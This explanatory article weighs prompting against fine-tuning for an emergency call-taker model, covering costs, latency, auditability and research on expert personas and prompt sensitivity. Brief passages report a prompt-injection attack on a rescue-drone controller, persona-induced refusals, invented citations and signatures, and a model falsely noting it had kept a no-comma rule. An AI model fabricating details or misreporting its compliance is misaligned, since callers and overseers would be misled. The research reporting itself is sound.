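The third row follows Google Cloud's advice to turn reasoning off or to its lowest setting for fine-tuned models, because they have learned from the training data to answer directly. Providers bill reasoning as output, so 500 tokens of it cost more than reading the whole cached role prompt. In the last row, Google charges 1.5 times the base price for a fine-tuned model outside the global endpoint, which exactly cancels the saving with these numbers.

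With OpenAI's models, fine-tuning may never break even. A request to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $0.0015, while one to the newer GPT-6 Luna, with the 20,000-token prompt cached, would cost about $0.0003.

For 35,000 phone calls, the prompted Gemini model would cost about $3,150 with caching, and fine-tuning would save about $1,050. Both sums are small compared with the staff time in F, so accuracy and ease of change should usually matter more to a centre than token prices.

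### When the protocol changes every month

A new protocol may require new training. If the full $20,000 recurred every month, the centre would need 35,000 phone calls a month to break even without caching, and 667,000 with it. In practice, it could reuse most of its training cases. Let R be the cost of each revision, beyond the retesting that an edited prompt would also need. In the long run, fine-tuning pays only if the monthly number of requests, n, satisfies

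n × (c_p − c_t) > R

If R is $5,000, this means about 8,800 phone calls a month without caching and 167,000 with it. Few emergency centres handle that many calls, so a role that changes monthly is usually cheaper to keep in a prompt.

### What long prompts do to memory and delay

Cached text still takes up memory on the computer that runs the model, which matters if the centre owns that computer. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value for every token, each containing 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 131,000 bytes, so a 20,000-token prompt takes up 2.6 gigabytes. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes. A graphics card with 48 gigabytes could hold the model and about 12 separate copies of the prompt. Calls can share one copy of a fixed opening, but each needs its own space for its conversation and retrieved documents.

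A longer prompt also delays the reply, because the model has to process the prompt before it can produce the first word. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 320 trillion for a model with 8 billion weights and a prompt of 20,000 tokens. An Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card performs at most about 155 trillion operations per second, so the caller would wait at least two seconds. If the opening of the prompt is cached and only 500 tokens are new, the minimum wait falls to about a twentieth of a second.

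These estimates leave out the attention heads' comparisons between tokens. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt 20 times as long needs about 400 times as many. Caching avoids repeating the comparisons within the prompt's opening, but each new token must still be compared with everything before it. Caching also doesn't free space in the context window.

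### The rescue drone: 20 seconds against 50 minutes

Emami and colleagues argue that prompting suits emergencies because it needs no training. Their case study covers one of the rescue drone's tasks, choosing which of ten temperature and humidity sensors to collect data from next. Each sensor keeps its readings in a queue of limited size, which overflows and loses data if the drone waits too long to collect from it. Data can also be lost over the weak radio link when the drone collects from a distant sensor.

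The language model bases each choice on the queue lengths, the quality of each link and the data loss after its previous choice. The prompted system took 30 steps and about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. The alternative, deep reinforcement learning, took 30,000 steps over 1,000 practice runs and about 50 minutes on a graphics card, roughly 150 times as long.

The comparison favours the language model in two ways. First, the reinforcement-learning controller started from nothing, while the language model had already learned a great deal in pre-training. A fine-tuned language model would be a closer comparison, and Emami and colleagues put the time for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model at nearly three hours on eight graphics cards. Second, a rescue team could train the controller before a disaster, so the 50 minutes would matter only if conditions on the day differed so much from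 the simulator that the team had to retrain it.

The 20 seconds on an ordinary processor also exclude the language model's computation. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI runs in data centres and does not release for others to install. But the design calls for a model on a server near the disaster area, partly to avoid depending on a distant data centre.

The reported delay of 0.3 to 0.7 milliseconds per decision is almost certainly too short to be the model's full response time. Light travels about 60 kilometres through optical fibre in 0.3 milliseconds, so the server would have to be within 30 kilometres even if the model answered instantly. The paper also reports 30 steps in 20 seconds, or 0.67 seconds per step, which would fit a delay of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. The simplest explanation is a mistake in the units, though the researchers may have timed only part of the process. Two thirds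 of a second is acceptable for choosing the next sensor, and separate low-level controllers would handle the flying.

The abstract reports less data loss than with conventional approaches. But the case study's graphs compare the prompted system with the same system under attack, so they don't show whether it loses less data than a trained controller. The attacker has no access to the model's weights but makes its choices worse by inserting a harmful example into the prompt. A drawback of easy editing is that anyone who can alter the prompt can alter the drone's behaviour. The researchers propose filtering the model's choices through fixed safety rules and leave field trials to future work.

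### Changing a rule and removing a case

To change a rule in a prompted role, someone edits a line and reruns the tests, and the next request uses the new text. In a fine-tuned model, the rule isn't stored in one place in the weights, so the centre has to correct every training case that follows the old rule and train again. It also has to repeat all the tests, because training can alter behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Putting the new rule in the fine-tuned model's prompt is quicker but risky. The triage model that Aljohani and colleagues trained disagreed with nurses far more often after they added handbook text to its prompt.

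The centre can also delete a transcript from the store if its urgency level is wrong, and no later prompt will contain it. Removing the transcript's influence from a fine-tuned model usually means training again without it. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training, helps only if it dates from before the model saw the transcript.

Prompts are also easier to audit. If the software logs every request, investigators can read exactly which rules and documents the model received before a call went wrong. They can use the log to check whether the instructions were at fault, though not to find out why the model answered as it did. With a fine-tuned model, investigators can read the training cases but can't easily tell which ones led to a particular answer. A centre should keep its own copies of its prompts. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for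 storing reusable prompts, and told developers to move their prompts into their own code.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

Customers can fine-tune only a few of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new training on 6 January 2027. Its fine-tuning price list contains only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI will shut down both models, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them, on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

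AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. When Amazon introduced fine-tuning for it, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Google released several models in the newer Gemini 4 series the same month. For good results, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, far fewer than the 70,000 or more that the children's hospital model needed to reach its best result. Google's documentation has excluded fine-tuning from its service-level agreements,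 the contracts that promise a level of availability. An emergency centre would need to check whether that exclusion still applies.

Even where fine-tuning is available, it ties a role to one model. A developer whose service used fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this problem in the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. Google had scheduled the model's shutdown for 17 June 2026, and the developer could not yet fine-tune any successor. Prompts are easier to move because they are text, although the new model may respond to them differently. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, delay and cost before switching.

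A centre that downloads a model's weights can keep its copy indefinitely, which avoids a forced shutdown. Customers can fine-tune Meta's Llama 3 models on Amazon's service and Google's Gemma 4 models on Google's service, or train either on their own hardware.

### Keeping patient data on site

Hospitals often cannot send patient data freely to an outside company. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for fine-tuning small models, citing the US health-privacy law HIPAA and the EU's data protection regulation, GDPR. They trained and ran all eight of their small models on one server with four graphics cards. They also used a local model to grade the diagnoses, so that patient data did not have to leave the site.

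To keep data on site, the hospital needs a model it can run itself, and it can either prompt or fine-tune that model. Fine-tuning matters here because only small models fit on the hospital's server, and those in the study did much worse at triage without it. Long prompts are also harder to run on a small server because of the memory use and delay described above.

Fine-tuning in the cloud may expose more data than prompting, because the centre has to upload thousands of past cases. A prompted role still sends each new caller's words to the provider, but its prompt can rely on written rules and a few invented or anonymised examples. Fine-tuned models can also reproduce fragments of their training data. Providers offer processing within a chosen region, usually for about 10 per cent more, but the centre still has to send them the data.

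### Combining prompting with training

Prompt distillation moves a role prompt's effect into the weights. A developer runs a model with the full role prompt on thousands of inputs and saves the answers, then trains a model to give the same answers without the prompt. Collecting 5,000 answers from the cached Gemini model in the example would cost about $22.50, and nobody would have to label them by hand. After a protocol change, the developer could edit the prompt, collect new answers and train again. Testing would still take time, and the trained model would learn the prompted model's mistakes.

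The same approach can transfer skills from a large model to a small one that fits on a local server. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends it for complex reasoning, including medical questions. It helps less when the small model already performs nearly as well as the large one.

Another method trains the stored context itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, start with the keys and values that a model computes for a set of examples. They then adjust these numbers by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. For each example i, with input x_i and answer y_i, training reduces the loss

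−log p(y_i | Θ without example i, x_i)

where Θ is the whole set of stored keys and values. Leaving out example i prevents the model from simply copying its answer.

On 26 language tasks with 16 examples each, this gave GPT-2 better accuracy than ordinary examples in the prompt. Its accuracy came close to that of test-time training, which fine-tunes a model with LoRA on a task's few examples. Its training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the time for test-time training grows with the square, so doubling the examples roughly quadruples it. Tests on other tasks used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

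With context tuning, an emergency centre would lose much of the convenience of prompts. The adjusted numbers are no longer readable as text, work with only one model, and take up as much memory as the original examples. The centre would also need access to the model's internal keys and values, which ordinary commercial APIs don't provide.

A third method trains a model to make better use of the examples in its prompt. Each training example includes several others as context. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and the interpretation of commands, and found that the choice of context examples matters a great deal.

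When the researchers chose the context at random, the models learned to ignore it. At test time, they gained little even from a nearly identical example, and did worse with it than models fine-tuned without any context. When the researchers always chose the most similar examples, the models generally did worse on inputs with no close match and became more likely to copy an answer from the context whether or not it fitted. To detect copying, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples and measured how often a model repeated one that belonged to an unrelated input.

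Mixing different kinds of context during training largely solved both problems. Some training prompts contained random examples, some contained the most similar examples, and some contained one similar example among random ones. The resulting models used close matches well and remained competitive when there were none.

This approach could suit a centre whose protocol changes every month. The centre could fine-tune a model once on calls with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant past cases, then update the store of cases without retraining. Malu and colleagues did not test written rules, so the centre would have to check that the model followed a new protocol that contradicted the training data.

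## Does telling a model it is an expert improve its answers?

A role statement is only a few words long, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of a prompt. AI companies recommend using one. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's advice to "assign a role", an Anthropic template with the words "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggestion "You are a world-class Python developer".

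In most tests, however, calling a model an expert has not made its answers to factual questions more accurate. It does change how the model writes. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* that a role also made all eight models they tested much worse at following exact instructions, which an emergency operator has to do all the time.

### The early case for expert roles

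Much of the enthusiasm for expert prompts goes back to 2023. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each request, then answer the request with that description in the prompt. When GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, it rated the expert answer higher in 48.5 per cent of cases and the ordinary answer higher in 23 per cent.

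The descriptions were much longer than a role statement and could contain part of the answer. For a request to describe an atom, the description was of a physicist who knew that protons and neutrons form a nucleus and that electrons orbit it in shells. The model therefore started with something like an outline. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108, and LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. When a single fixed sentence told the model to answer as an expert, its answers averaged about 109 words.

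GPT-4 was rating general quality, without an answer key. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that accuracy on reasoning problems rose by an average of only 1 per cent with the same method (p = 0.21). A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five if the method had no effect.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) describes a two-stage method that sets up the role before asking the question. On most of twelve benchmarks, it did better than both the plain question and the question followed by a request to think step by step. The researchers suggest that playing a role indirectly prompts the model to reason in steps. If so, the benefit should be smaller with current models, many of which do this without being asked. The researchers chose their role prompts by hand, which they warn may not always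 give the best results.

### Accuracy on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on four families of open models: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Most of the roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects such as law, medicine and physics. Compared with prompts that gave no role, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly improved it.

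A model given a lawyer's role did better on legal questions than one given a doctor's role, but matching the role to the subject improved results by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

Picking the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy a good deal, but that gain could be largely luck. Suppose a model normally gets a question wrong, and each of the 162 roles has a 2 per cent chance of making it answer correctly. If the roles acted independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^162, or about 96 per cent. Real roles are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. But Zheng and colleagues also trained programs to predict the best role for a question, and these did little better than choosing at random.

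Basil and colleagues tested six commercial models from OpenAI and Google on harder questions. These included 198 doctoral-level questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65 per cent, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, which reduces the effect of chance on the results.

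On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model, but it may also be chance, since they tested many combinations. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained, for example, 8.9 points when told it was an engineering expert. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain.

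One weakness of the comparison is that the standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The results therefore show what a claim of world-class expertise adds to that description, and a comparison with no description might have come out slightly differently.

Roles can also make a model refuse to answer. When given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined an average of 10.56 times out of 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. An emergency centre should check for this, because a model with the role of a medical dispatcher might decline to advise a caller who smells gas.

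### Irrelevant details and longer descriptions

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report somewhat better results for expert roles. They tested nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best. With a role written for each question, such as "expert in ancient history", it improved on 37 per cent of tasks and got worse on none.

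In most of these successes, the role made no difference. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with each step towards a more specialised expert and by 0.2 points with each step towards a closer match with the subject. Very specific roles sometimes made results worse. With them, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22 per cent of tasks and better on only half as many.

Details irrelevant to the task did more damage. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Fatima, or one of six favourite colours. The worst of these lowered scores by almost 30 points in one case, and scores changed significantly in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. These figures exaggerate the typical effect, because the researchers reported only the worst name or colour for each task. A centre usually picks one name and keeps it, so it would normally lose much less.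 But it can't know in advance whether it has picked a bad one, so if the call-taker will introduce itself as Anna, the centre should test with that name in the prompt.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its answers. In another, they had the model answer without a role and then revise the answer in the role. These measures helped the two largest Llama and Qwen models but generally made smaller ones worse.

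Longer expert descriptions can lower accuracy further. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, had models write descriptions of different lengths. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a role, 68.0 with the shortest description and 66.3 with the longest. They suggest that the role shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

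In one example, Mistral-7B was asked to find the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, it correctly reasoned that only a pair of ones totals less than 3, which gives 35 out of 36. When told it was a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 and concluded that nine rolls would total less than 3.

Some of the larger losses may have another cause. With matching expert roles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4 to 46.3 per cent on MMLU, and from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent on its social science questions. Each question has four options, so a model that had only lost access to its knowledge should still score at least about 25 per cent by guessing. The role probably interfered with how the model chose or presented a letter rather than with its knowledge of the facts. This is still a problem for software that has to read the answer.

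### Medical questions and triage

Tests with factual medical questions show much the same pattern. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) reports tests of seven doctors' roles, including "emergency doctor", on six models and three sets of medical questions. The roles did not significantly improve accuracy, and telling the model it was an expert rather than a medical student made no significant difference. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the role of a practising physician gave the lowest accuracy of all the prompt styles tested on five small models. Phi-3 Mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 per cent with a direct question to 26.5 per cent with the role.

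Triage is different because it requires a decision about risk as well as knowledge. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, added one sentence, such as "You are an emergency department nurse", to the system prompts of five medical models and kept everything else the same. The models chose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care for 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases.

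Giving the models the role of an emergency physician or nurse raised their accuracy on the emergency patients by up to about 20 points but lowered it on the routine cases by about 10. The role may have improved the models' judgement about emergencies, but a simpler possibility is that it made them choose emergency care more often.

This could happen with a model that ignores the symptoms and picks "emergency" for 60 per cent of patients and "routine" for the rest, if a role statement would raise the "emergency" share to 80 per cent. The table shows the model's accuracy in two invented groups of patients.

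| Group | "Emergency" for 60% | "Emergency" for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% need emergency care, 5% routine | 59% | 77% |
| 20% need emergency care, 80% routine | 44% | 32% |

The model gains 18 points in one group and loses 12 in the other without having learned anything about patients. The real models did read the symptoms, so this can't fully explain their results, but the pattern is close to what Abdullahi and colleagues found. They describe a role as a prior, like the starting probabilities in the Bayesian account of prompting. A centre that used an emergency physician's role on a line that receives mostly minor complaints could send too many ambulances.

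The researchers also tried "bold" and "cautious" versions of the emergency physician, but asking for caution did not reliably make the models more cautious. The 72-billion-parameter model rated 72 per cent of cases as emergencies as the cautious physician and 69 per cent as the bold one. Two of the other models chose emergency care more often as the bold physician. A written rule about when to send an ambulance would set the level of caution more directly.

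### Large gains on reasoning problems

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. In one version they took the role from a list of eight, such as mathematician or physician, and in the other they asked each model to name the most suitable role. The reported gains reach 44 points, but the method also produced large losses. The table shows percentages for three models.

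| Model and benchmark | Plain question | Step by step | Role from the list | Role the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, algebra | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, everyday science | 85.4 | 32.8 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1, algebra | 80.3 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1, everyday science | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| Phi-4 14B, everyday science | 73.2 | 64.6 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

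The 44-point gain was for Gemma on algebra, compared with the step-by-step prompt. Without a role, the model did about as well as guessing among the five options. Yet it solved 86 per cent of school arithmetic problems, where the role added only about one point. On everyday science, adding just the words "Let's think step by step" appears to have lowered its score by more than 50 points. Changes this large and erratic suggest a problem with the scoring.

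The scoring software graded the first text in each response that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a response that discussed option A before settling on D could count as A. A role that led the model to state its answer first would raise the score even if the model solved no more problems. The gains for the stronger models are more believable, but Khan and colleagues chose those models' roles by trying all eight on GPT-4o-mini and keeping the best for each task. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role for algebra, it scored almost 12 points lower than with the plain question.

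### More depth, less clarity

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a role improves a long answer. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests in eight categories, and had an LLM judge score the responses out of 10. Long expert descriptions raised scores in five categories, including extracting information from text (up 0.65) and science and engineering (up 0.60). They lowered scores in mathematics, the humanities and coding (down 0.65). Several of these changes may be noise, because MT-Bench has only ten questions per category and the margins of error for coding were about 0.6 points without a role and 1.0 with one.

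A "safety monitor" role produced a clearer gain, raising one model's refusals of harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent on one benchmark. A minimal version of the role produced about half that increase. The safety monitor role is close to an instruction because its title specifies what to watch for.

Hu and colleagues then developed PRISM to keep the gains from roles without the losses. It fine-tunes a model with LoRA on the answers that a role improved, and adds a switch that sends other requests to the original model. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its MMLU score, and its MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

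In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered each of 1,140 open-ended questions without a role, with a one-line role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a longer role description that software chose from a collection of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of six scores |
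|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| One-line role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Longer description | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The averages are nearly identical because the gains in depth and the losses in clarity cancel out. The longer descriptions produced answers with more caveats, technical terms and structured recommendations. This helped slightly when someone wanted advice, for instance about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, but hurt when someone wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. The average for medical questions rose from 4.39 to 4.46 with the longer descriptions.

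These results come from one answering model and one judge. But an emergency centre should give more weight to the loss of clarity than to the gain in depth, because a frightened caller needs short, plain sentences.

### Roles and exact instructions

Ji and colleagues started from real conversations in which people had given a chatbot a role. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except for a phrase such as "as a data scientist". They gave both versions one to three constraints that a program could check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a given phrase. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs of requests, and one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, also played the user for up to five exchanges.

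An LLM judge scored the content from 1 to 5 using a checklist for each task, which was written from the version without a role. The table shows the share of requests for which each model met every constraint, and each model's score for expert depth.

| Model | Constraints met, no role (%) | Constraints met, with role (%) | Depth, no role | Depth, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | 2.56 | 3.55 |
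| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | 1.99 | 2.04 |

With a role, every model met all the constraints less often, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the constraints, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the drop. Six models gave clearly deeper answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, and its scores for correctness and for completing the task properly fell slightly. Llama's small gain in depth was not statistically significant, so the role made these two models meet all the constraints less often with little or no benefit.

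One request shows how a role can lead a model to break an instruction. The user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German text, and allowed no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When given the role of an analyst, it also introduced and explained the pattern, and noted that the pattern contained no commas "as per your instruction". The pattern did follow the rule, but the explanation contained four commas.

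Longer answers explain little of the fall in compliance with constraints. Ji and colleagues estimated that the role multiplied the odds of meeting a constraint by 0.124, or by 0.127 after adjusting for answer length. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as required or forbidden words, length limits and fixed closing phrases, and less for those on titles and section labels.

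Longer answers accounted for part of the gains in depth. In the Qwen models, the average gain was 0.97 points over all pairs, but still 0.46 over pairs with answers of similar length. In one example, a user asked for a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When the model was given the role of a data scientist, its answer included a warning that giving fluids aggressively, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer without a role described only a general prediction method.

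### Unsupported details

The judge in the same study also scored how well answers avoided specific claims, such as statistics, names and citations, that had no support in the conversation. It did not check the claims against outside sources, so some may have been true. These scores changed much less than those for depth. They fell slightly but significantly in five models, showed no significant change in two, and rose slightly in GPT-5.4.

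The Qwen models gave longer answers in a role, and longer answers have more room for unsupported details. The role's effect on these details disappeared after adjusting for length. Readers still get more unsupported details, because the role makes the answers longer, but the result suggests that limiting answer length could help.

The researchers categorized 321 such failures from Qwen3.5-397B. About a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved names of people, places or institutions. In the most extreme case, a model without a role refused to write a medical case study that referred to nonexistent images. When given the role of a medical researcher, it wrote the case study and later added an invented journal reference and the signature of an invented doctor. A model in the role of a call-taker could make the same kind of error by promising an ambulance in six minutes when its prompt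 gives no arrival time.

Unsupported details also persisted through the conversation. In the four Qwen models, the score for avoiding them fell by 7 to 8 points out of 100 between the first and second exchange and had not recovered by the fifth. Answers with a role scored lower throughout than those without one. Scores stayed low partly because each one covered the whole conversation so far, so an early invention kept counting. This way of scoring still suits a phone call, where a caller who has heard a wrong arrival time may go on relying on it.

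Ji and colleagues had four models from different companies judge the same 200 pairs of answers. In all four models' judgments, roles increased depth and unsupported detail, though by differing amounts. The judgments conflicted on whether roles made answers more correct, so the study doesn't reliably answer that question.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things, so the same role could appear to help, hurt or do nothing. A multiple-choice exam mostly tests whether a model can recall a fact or work something out, and calling it a "world-class expert" gives it neither the fact nor the method. A judge who scores depth will notice the technical terms and recommendations that a role brings out. Triage depends partly on how willing a model is to call a case urgent, and a role can make it more or less willing.

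The effect of a role also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues found that models with more training in following system prompts lost more on MMLU when given a role, and gained more on safety. But in models that had learned to reason from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost any role improved scores for reasoning, coding and science. A matching expert did no better than an unrelated one, so the extra text seems to have helped more than the role did. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor also responded differently to roles, so a centre can't assume a role statement that works with one model will work with the next version.

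A third source of variation is the rest of the prompt. In most of these tests, the prompt contained only a role and a question, so the role was the model's only clue about what kind of answer to give. A full role prompt gives many others. In the earlier Bayesian example, a role statement mattered much less once the prompt contained past cases. By the same logic, "You are an emergency operator" should add less to a prompt that already contains the questions to ask and the rules for sending an ambulance.

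That reasoning may not apply to the drawbacks of roles. Ji and colleagues put the constraints directly in the request, and the role still made the models break them more often. A role seems to bring a style of writing, such as introducing and explaining everything, that can conflict with written rules.

### A call-taker with a fixed protocol

The fall in instruction-following is the most important of these findings for an operator who must follow a protocol exactly. The constraints on which it fell most resemble parts of an emergency protocol. A required phrase is like a scripted question, a forbidden word is like a ban on naming a diagnosis, and a length limit is like the rule to ask one question at a time. Bans on commas are arbitrary, though, and rules that fit the role might be easier to keep. The roles also came from users' messages, whereas a centre would put both its role and its protocol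 in the system prompt.

A cautious centre would describe the job plainly, leave out claims of expertise and invented biography, and concentrate on the rules. Many prompts for emergency work do the opposite. The triage prompt Zhang used, for example, describes the model as a nurse with more than twenty years of experience. Nothing in these studies suggests that claiming this experience improves the urgency ratings. When exact wording is essential, ordinary software can also supply the scripted question or check that the model's reply contains it.

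None of these studies tested a full role prompt containing an organisation's own rules, past cases and retrieved documents. The fuller prompts in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* described an expert's manner and contained no worked examples. The effect of a role statement in a real call-taker's prompt is therefore unknown and could be smaller than in these tests, or even reversed.

A centre can measure the role statement's effect cheaply by running the same test calls with and without it and counting the calls in which the model breaks the protocol. Only calls where the two versions differ help show whether the statement matters. Suppose that just one version breaks the protocol in 40 of 500 calls, and that in 27 of those 40 it is the version with the role statement. If the statement made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time,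 so the centre would have good reason to delete the statement.

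## How much do results vary with wording, examples and repeated runs?

Some calls in such a test might have gone differently if the centre had run the same prompt again. A model's results can change with the prompt's wording and format, with the choice and order of past cases, and by chance between identical runs. With current models, these differences usually move the average score by only a few points, but they can still change what happens on an individual call.

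### Wording and format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt details that don't affect meaning, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity. A format's performance with one model was also a poor predictor of its performance with another.

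Rewording the instructions can change results substantially. The review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, an early test on emergency work, found a smaller effect. ChatGPT 4 sorted simulated patients using START, a protocol for rapid triage after disasters. Differences between prompts accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in its answers, and repeats of the same prompt accounted for 14 per cent.

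Evidence is mixed on whether better models are less sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3 models judge whether a passage answers a search query, using ten wordings of the same instruction. The standard deviation of the scores was 9.1 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model. But in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where models scored recorded attempts at a task, larger models tended to be more sensitive to wording. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more so.

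### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. On multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options instead of reading its reply. On open questions, they often use software that expects answers in one format. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", software that expects the letter may mark a correct answer wrong.

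In one study, researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates when they scored it by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation; 1.7 would fit.) On mathematics, a carefully written scoring program gave results about as stable as the judge's.

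One of the two main replies to this argument is that an LLM judge has a prompt too, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how sensitive the judge is to its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same answer under two judging prompts with the same meaning on only 7 of 10 questions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), small changes to a judge's prompt shifted its agreement with the reference by 1 to 5 points, while changing the randomness of its answers shifted it by at most 0.6 points.

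In Hua and colleagues' own data, people checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On doctoral-level science questions, this share was 48 per cent. Average accuracy hides such changes when gains on some questions offset losses on others.

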